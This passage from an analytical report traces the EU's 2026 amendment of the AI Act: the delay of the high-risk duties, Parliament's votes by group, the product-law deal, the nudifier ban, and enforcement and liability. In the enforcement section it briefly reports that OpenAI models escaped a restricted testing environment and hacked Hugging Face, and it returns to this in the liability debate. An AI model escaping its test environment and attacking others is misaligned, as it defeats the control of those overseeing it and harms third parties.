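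MEPs still had to decide what kind of delay to accept. Parliament gave the file to Kokalari and McNamara, as Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported in January, so neither of the groups that had opposed any delay led the work. According to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*, the two Omnibus co-rapporteurs rejected the conditional delay in their report to the committees and proposed fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

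The case for fixed dates was that providers could plan their testing, documentation and outside assessment around a known day instead of guessing when the Commission would declare the standards good enough. Kokalari said MEPs wanted "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules". The Socialists had also appealed to legal certainty in November, when they said a delay would destroy it. But once the Commission had formally proposed a delay, companies could no longer rely on August 2026.

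Fixed dates also answer part of the Greens' objection. If the rules took effect only once the standards were ready, a company could delay them, up to the final limit, by slowing the standards down. Caroli wrote that, in a company's place, "I would do my best to delay standards even further". With fixed dates, late standards no longer delay the rules automatically. They could still lead to calls for a second postponement, and governments and companies had just seen such a call succeed.

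To get certainty, MEPs accepted the longest delay on offer. They chose the same months that the Commission had proposed as its final limits, giving up any chance of an earlier start. Annex III systems gained 16 months and Annex I systems a year. The Council also wanted fixed dates, as Fergurson and Sochacka (2026) noted in *Plenary round-up*, so MEPs did not have to win them from governments as a concession.

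MEPs who disliked the delay got other provisions in the same text. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists a duty on providers to help improve AI literacy among their staff, limits on using sensitive personal data to correct bias, and a call for enough money and expert staff for the AI Office. MEPs also shortened the extra time companies would get to start watermarking AI-generated content, setting the deadline at 2 November 2026 instead of the Commission's proposed 2 February 2027. They added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. An MEP who voted for the whole text may have cared more about any of these provisions than about the dates.

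### The votes of March 2026

On 5 March Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that the shadow rapporteurs were seeking to delay the rules and that a majority of MEPs favoured stopping the clock. The shadow rapporteurs included Benifei and van Sparrentak, whose groups had rejected a delay in November.

IMCO and LIBE adopted their joint position later that month by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. McNamara said he was glad to have found a compromise acceptable to "at least the centrist parties", and singled out the nudifier ban. On 26 March the full Parliament approved the position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The table shows the votes by group, counted from the lists of names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026).

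| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 0 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 101 | 2 | 3 |
| Patriots for Europe | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| ECR | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew | 57 | 0 | 12 |
| Greens/EFA | 38 | 7 | 3 |
| The Left | 9 | 25 | 3 |
| ESN | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| Non-attached | 15 | 11 | 0 |

The EPP, the Socialists and Renew together cast 325 votes for the position, a narrow majority of the 637 MEPs who took part. It would have passed without votes from the groups to the right of the EPP.

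Most signatories of the November letters voted in favour. All five from Renew did, including Hahn and McNamara, and so did nine of the ten Greens, including Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak. The tenth, Saskia Bricmont, voted against. Of the six Socialist signatories, Alex Agius Saliba and Christel Schaldemose voted for the text, Birgit Sippel abstained, and Benifei, Laura Ballarín and Romana Jerković do not appear among the voters. Benifei's absence is not evidence of a protest, since MEPs miss votes for many reasons and most of his group supported the text. Voss voted in favour, which is consistent with his earlier complaint that the deadlines were too short, but less so with his warning against talk of rewriting the Act.

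The dissent within Renew came from a part of the group that had sounded uneasy from the start. Fabienne Keller, Renew's coordinator in LIBE, was one of the 12 who abstained. She had called some of the omnibus provisions "concerning" on the day the Commission proposed them.

After negotiations with the Council, the two dates remained in the law that Parliament approved in June, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools*.

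### Lagodinsky's objection

A week after voting for Parliament's position, Lagodinsky described a serious weakness in it. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin does not have to meet them unless someone significantly changes it. Lagodinsky called this "a loophole" and "a weak spot" in an interview for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026).

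The exemption was in the original Act, but postponing the start date makes it cover more systems. Suppose a company launches software in January 2027 that ranks job applicants. Under the original timetable, the high-risk duties would already have applied for five months, and the company would have had to meet them before selling the software. Under the new timetable, the company can sell it without meeting any of them, then or later, because it launches before the cut-off of 2 December 2027. Caroli, who also used hiring as an example, told Soares that such a system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". A competitor that launches identical software on 3 December 2027 must meet every duty from the first day.

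Systems meant for public authorities must comply in 2030 even if nobody changes them, but a private employer's hiring software has no such deadline. A 16-month postponement can therefore exempt some products for as long as they stay in use.

Lagodinsky also expected the delay to give companies an incentive to launch systems early, especially "the more risky ones, because those are the ones that have most obligations". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, likewise predicted a race to market before the end of 2027. Neither pointed to a company that was already doing this. But the reasoning is sound, and fixed dates if anything strengthen it, because a company that knows when the rules start also knows when it has to launch to avoid them.

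The exemption's practical effect will depend on what counts as a significant change. Developers update AI products often, and an old hiring system that its maker redesigns in 2028 would lose its exemption. Counting smaller updates as significant would bring many systems under the rules within a few years, while counting only major redesigns would let companies keep improving exempt products. It might also tempt them to hold back larger improvements, including ones that would make a system safer.

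Those who backed the delay do not seem to have answered this objection directly. Soares interviewed McNamara for the same article, but the remarks she reports are about product laws and the nudifier ban. Their best reply is probably that some cut-off is unavoidable, because applying the duties to products already in use would force employers and other buyers to stop using systems that were lawful when they bought them, or pay to rebuild them. That justifies an exemption, but it does not explain why one for private users should never expire when the Act already sets an end date for public authorities.

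On 26 March, Parliament voted on three amendments to the paragraph on existing systems. Two drew their support mainly from the groups to the right of the EPP, and the third mainly from The Left and some of the Greens. None won more than 196 votes.

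## Product rules, the final deal and the split vote, April 2026 to now

By April 2026, Parliament and the Council had agreed on when the duties for high-risk AI should begin. They still disagreed about AI built into products such as machinery, medical devices and toys. Some negotiators wanted the makers of these products to comply with the AI Act, while others wanted them to comply only with the safety law for each product.

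Annex I of the Act sorts those safety laws into two sections. Section A then contained twelve laws, and makers of the products they cover would have to meet the Act's high-risk duties directly, in addition to the product law. Very little of the Act applies directly to Section B products, such as aircraft. Instead, the Commission has to write similar requirements into each sector's own rules. If a law moves from Section A to Section B, the makers' AI duties therefore depend on what the Commission writes into those rules rather than directly on the Act.

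Parliament's position of 26 March already allowed lighter duties for products covered by their own safety laws. Soares described a renewed push over the overlap between those laws and the AI Act, which could exempt some AI systems in medical devices, toys or connected cars. McNamara, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak had all voted for Parliament's position, so the April dispute was about how far to relax the rules for these products.

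### One rulebook per product

The EPP's case was about cost and duplication. In the EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026), Kokalari and Voss called for fewer overlapping rules, with existing industry rules as the single framework for each product. Kokalari thought companies might leave out useful and safe features if the rules were too strict or unclear. "We should not treat low-risk AI like high-risk AI," she said.

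German Chancellor Friedrich Merz also backed a push to ease the rules for industrial AI, and Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation", according to Bracy in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The industry association Digital Europe estimated unnecessary compliance costs at up to €31 billion, though its members have an interest in a high figure.

McNamara accepted that overlapping rules can be hard for companies to manage. But he told Soares that shifting AI rules into product laws could delay harmonised standards in those sectors and deregulate instead of simplifying. The standards bodies were writing their AI standards for the Act, and separate requirements in each product law might need separate standards too. Lagodinsky called the idea "very dangerous" because the product laws lack AI-specific safeguards. He also thought it would complicate matters for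 companies selling in several sectors, since each sector could have different requirements.

Caroli gave the example of a doll with a built-in chatbot that tells a child to do something harmful. She said that if toys were moved out of the Act, nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until lawmakers added AI rules to the toy law.

The two sides were partly talking about different products. Kokalari's examples were low-risk features, while the critics were thinking of products in which the AI itself could do damage. It does seem wasteful to put a harmless feature through the full high-risk procedure, but a narrower definition of high-risk AI would fix that without moving any product law out of the Act. The Act already let manufacturers build its checks into their existing risk and quality procedures, which weakens the claim that they would have to do everything twice.

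### The talks fail in April

Negotiators met on 28 April and gave up after twelve hours, at about two in the morning. Parliament pushed to move product laws into Section B, and the Council resisted. Governments had pressed for a delay in 2025, but they were now defending the Act's structure against Parliament's lead negotiator.

In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*, van Sparrentak called the breakdown a "German EPP coup together with the far right". The group accused Virkkunen of proposing a two-week halt instead of acting as an honest broker, and claimed that Merz and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had given the orders. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiated for the Greens in LIBE, also blamed "part of Renew". Kokalari said that Parliament had voted for a strong mandate to simplify the Act and only needed more time, and that it was up to the Council to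 show that it was "serious about cutting bureaucracy".

The kind of majority the Greens described was available, since the EPP, ECR, Patriots and ESN together had about 377 of Parliament's 718 sitting members. Kokalari could therefore credibly threaten to reject a deal she disliked. The Greens offered no evidence for the alleged orders from Merz and von der Leyen. Kokalari's claim to a mandate was fair to the extent that Parliament had voted for less overlap, and by a much wider margin than the right alone could have produced.

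Benifei was more measured, saying that a complete shift to product laws would break the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics" and suggesting that Parliament explore alternatives with the Council. The failure also put the agreed delay at risk, which van Sparrentak said would hurt the European companies that had prepared.

### What the May deal changed for products

Negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May. They moved one of the twelve laws, the Machinery Regulation, to Section B and left the other eleven in Section A.

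Under the original Act, the maker of a factory robot that uses AI to stop its arm when a worker comes too close would have had to meet the high-risk duties directly. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the final text of the amending law, instead requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These requirements must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight and incident reporting, ensure a consistent level of protection, and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can use those written for the AI Act, which partly addresses McNamara's concern about delay.

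McNamara called this "a limited change on machinery products, with clear safeguards". That seems right as the text is written, but the safeguards depend on the Commission finishing on time. If the Commission is late, the Act's own high-risk requirements will not apply to the robot in the meantime.

Voss's comment on the deal gives some support to Lagodinsky's suspicion that the real aim was exemption. In EPP Group's *Agreement reached* (2026), Voss called for "generally avoiding any additional requirements for AI in sector-specific legislation", because they would create duplicate structures. His reason makes sense for medical devices, which remain under the AI Act. But for machinery, the additional requirements are supposed to replace the Act, so they would not duplicate it, and avoiding them would leave neither in place.

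For the eleven laws still in Section A, the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it can limit. It can limit them only where the product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The consumer organisation BEUC saw this as a back door to later deregulation, according to *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026). The risk is smaller than that suggests, since either Parliament or the Council can block each of these delegated acts. But the Commission first judges what counts as equivalent, and MEPs who disagree will need a majority to block its decision.

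The deal also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. Software that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A system that schedules a lift to save electricity would normally not be high-risk, but one whose failure could trap or injure passengers still would be. The change addresses much of Kokalari's complaint about low-risk features, and the test still depends on possible harm rather than on how the maker describes the software.

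### The ban on nudifiers

The deal's main new restriction was the nudifier ban, which now also covers child sexual abuse material. Köver reports that the ban became a priority after users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made millions of non-consensual deepfakes within days in early 2026. Caroli had warned that the Council's preferred start date, around February 2027, would allow almost a year of harm. McNamara had hoped for July 2026. The deal set the start date at 2 December 2026, so the ban is now in force.

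McNamara called the measure "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That is accurate for apps built for that purpose, but the ban on general image generators is conditional. A provider breaks the law if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes, and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. A photo editor that undresses people on request and has no filter would be illegal. One with good filters would probably be lawful even if a determined user occasionally got round them, but an organisation that used it to make such images would still break the law.

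Two researchers at CDT had complained that earlier drafts required "effective" safeguards without explaining what would be enough. The final preamble gives more guidance by listing measures such as refusal training and output filters and tying adequacy to the state of the art. The researchers also worried that checking consent may itself create privacy risks, a problem that is harder to resolve. The ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people, and Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance feared that the word "identifiable" would create loopholes in enforcement.

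### The vote of 16 June

Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The roll call shows how far the groups' support had shifted since March.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | For in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 | 167 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 | 101 |
| Renew | 57 | 0 | 11 | 57 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 | 38 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 | 83 |
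| ECR | 13 | 0 | 62 | 74 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 | 9 |
| ESN | 0 | 0 | 22 | 25 |
| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 | 15 |

Almost all of the lost support came from the right. The Patriots, ECR and ESN had cast 182 votes for Parliament's position in March but only 33 for the final deal, and they supplied 135 of the abstentions. In March the ECR had backed the committees' text as "a step in the right direction" (ECR Group, *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*). By June its negotiator Piotr Müller was saying that the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development (Pisonero Hernández, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Patriots tabled a motion to reject the deal, which failed by 468 votes to 135, but only six of them then voted against the text.

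The EPP, Socialists and Renew cast 338 votes for the deal, more than half of those taking part. Groups further right could therefore abstain to show their disappointment without endangering the delay, which they also wanted.

The Left opposed the deal for the opposite reason. In the debate, both The Left and the Greens said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act, though they welcomed the nudifier ban. But most Greens voted in favour, as rejecting the deal by then would have meant losing both the ban and the delay. Most Socialists also voted in favour, including Alex Agius Saliba, who in November had signed the group's letter against any delay. No EPP or Renew member voted against the final text, so neither Voss nor Hahn did, whatever their reservations.

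French MEPs were the clearest national exception. Only seven of the 73 who took part voted for the deal, while nine voted against and 57 abstained. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus: A Vote Less Consensus-Driven Than It Seems*, reports that the French members of Renew and of the Socialists mostly abstained, and that some French Socialists voted against. The whole Socialist group cast only four votes against, so at most four came from its French members.

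### The Socialists' demands and the law

The Council approved the law on 29 June. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the original high-risk duties would have begun. The table compares the law with what S&D demanded on the AI Act in November 2025.

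| Demand | Result in the adopted law |
|---|---|
| No delay | Refused: 16 months for Annex III systems, a year for Annex I |
| Keep Article 27, on fundamental rights assessments | Met: users may reuse parts of their data protection assessments |
| No changes to Annex III or the definitions | Partly met: Annex III is unchanged, but "safety component" is narrower |
| Strengthen AI literacy | Refused: companies must support staff literacy but no longer ensure a sufficient level |
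| No weakening of registration | Mostly met: exempted systems stay in the database, with less information |
| No wider use of sensitive data to correct bias | Refused: more companies may use it, under strict conditions |

Negotiators recovered part of what the Commission had proposed to drop on registration and AI literacy. Lawmakers removed only two of the nine registration items, but one was the provider's short summary of why its system is not high-risk. A journalist can still see that a company has exempted its hiring software and which exemption it used, but not the company's reasoning. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

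Lawmakers also removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through an implementing act. This ended Parliament's only formal chance to object to a code, so MEPs will have to keep relying on letters and meetings to influence the codes.

### Too much or too little?

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* summarises a joint analysis by groups that include European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International and Access Now. They argue that the reform should never have happened, because it reopened a law before its main protections applied, on weak evidence and without a proper impact assessment. They say companies that dislike a new law can now treat its implementation as a second chance to weaken it. This argument is hard to dismiss, because a campaign for delay has just succeeded. But governments had also failed to appoint authorities, which would have caused trouble in August whatever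 companies wanted.

On machinery, they worry about workers. Factory AI can set the pace of work, allocate tasks and monitor staff, and a manufacturer might present such a system as mere optimisation. The Machinery Regulation deals mainly with physical safety. The risk is real but limited, because Annex III still covers AI that employers use to monitor workers or to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour. A system that only sets the speed of a production line is more likely to fall outside Annex III, even if the people working beside it suffer.

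The groups give little weight to how the law strengthened enforcement. The AI Office now has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those inside the largest platforms and search engines. It can carry out inspections and impose fines and daily penalties. Benifei had wanted a stronger office. A national regulator would struggle to supervise such companies alone.

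The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes nearly the opposite complaint in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She praises the nudifier ban but argues that lawmakers mostly gained time without fixing the Act's design faults. The standards are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that suits one may be nearly useless in another. Few assessment bodies are competent under several laws at once. Standards that companies are waiting for in 2026 may still be missing in December 2027.

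Raposo is right that setting a new date does not produce a standard. Her point about standards that must fit every sector also supports the EPP's case for product-specific rules. But she somewhat understates what the reform does. It gives assessment bodies a single application procedure, temporarily lets some bodies already approved under product laws assess high-risk AI, and requires the Commission to publish guidance on the overlaps by August 2027. These changes address the shortages she describes, but whether they are enough will depend on how many qualified bodies apply.

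### Enforcement and liability since July

The AI Office gained its powers to enforce the GPAI rules on 2 August 2026. The month before, OpenAI models had escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was unclear what the office could do about this, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people, fewer than the 100 that the Code's drafters had wanted.

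The Commission sent several companies requests for information later in August, but Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-moving technology. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that in Parliament's debate on 22 October he proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems reach the market. Voss had wanted lighter duties for companies that put AI in ordinary products, but he had also signed the 2025 letter asking for stricter treatment of the most powerful models, so his proposal was less of a reversal than it may seem.

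In the same debate, Lagodinsky, another negotiator, proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would bind the United States and China. McNamara, also a negotiator, said that Europe had to talk to China even where the two disagreed.

Within the EU, the sharper dispute was about liability. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Benifei argues that the AI Act does not fill the gap, because a fine punishes a company without compensating its victims, who may still struggle to prove fault and causation. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. She compared AI companies with the maker of an exploding phone charger: "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages".

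*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, and that Socialists and Greens were living on "a completely different planet". This does not answer Benifei's point, because the Act is enforced by fines, which do not compensate injured people. Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave a better answer, saying that the revised Product Liability Directive covers some of these claims and that governments had shown little willingness to agree on more. But product liability generally concerns goods that a company has put on the market. The Hugging Face attack came from models still in testing, so it is closer to an accident at the charger factory than to a faulty charger in someone's home. Van Sparrentak's demand to cover development therefore fits the attack better than her charger comparison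 does.

These arguments were about enforcing the Act and adding laws alongside it, rather than amending it again. The Commission has begun preparing for the duties that survived, and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for the Article 27 assessments that the Socialists had made their red line (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The product dispute will return to Parliament when the Commission adopts its delegated acts on lighter duties, due by 2 August 2027. MEPs will have three months to object to each one, or six if they ask for an extension.
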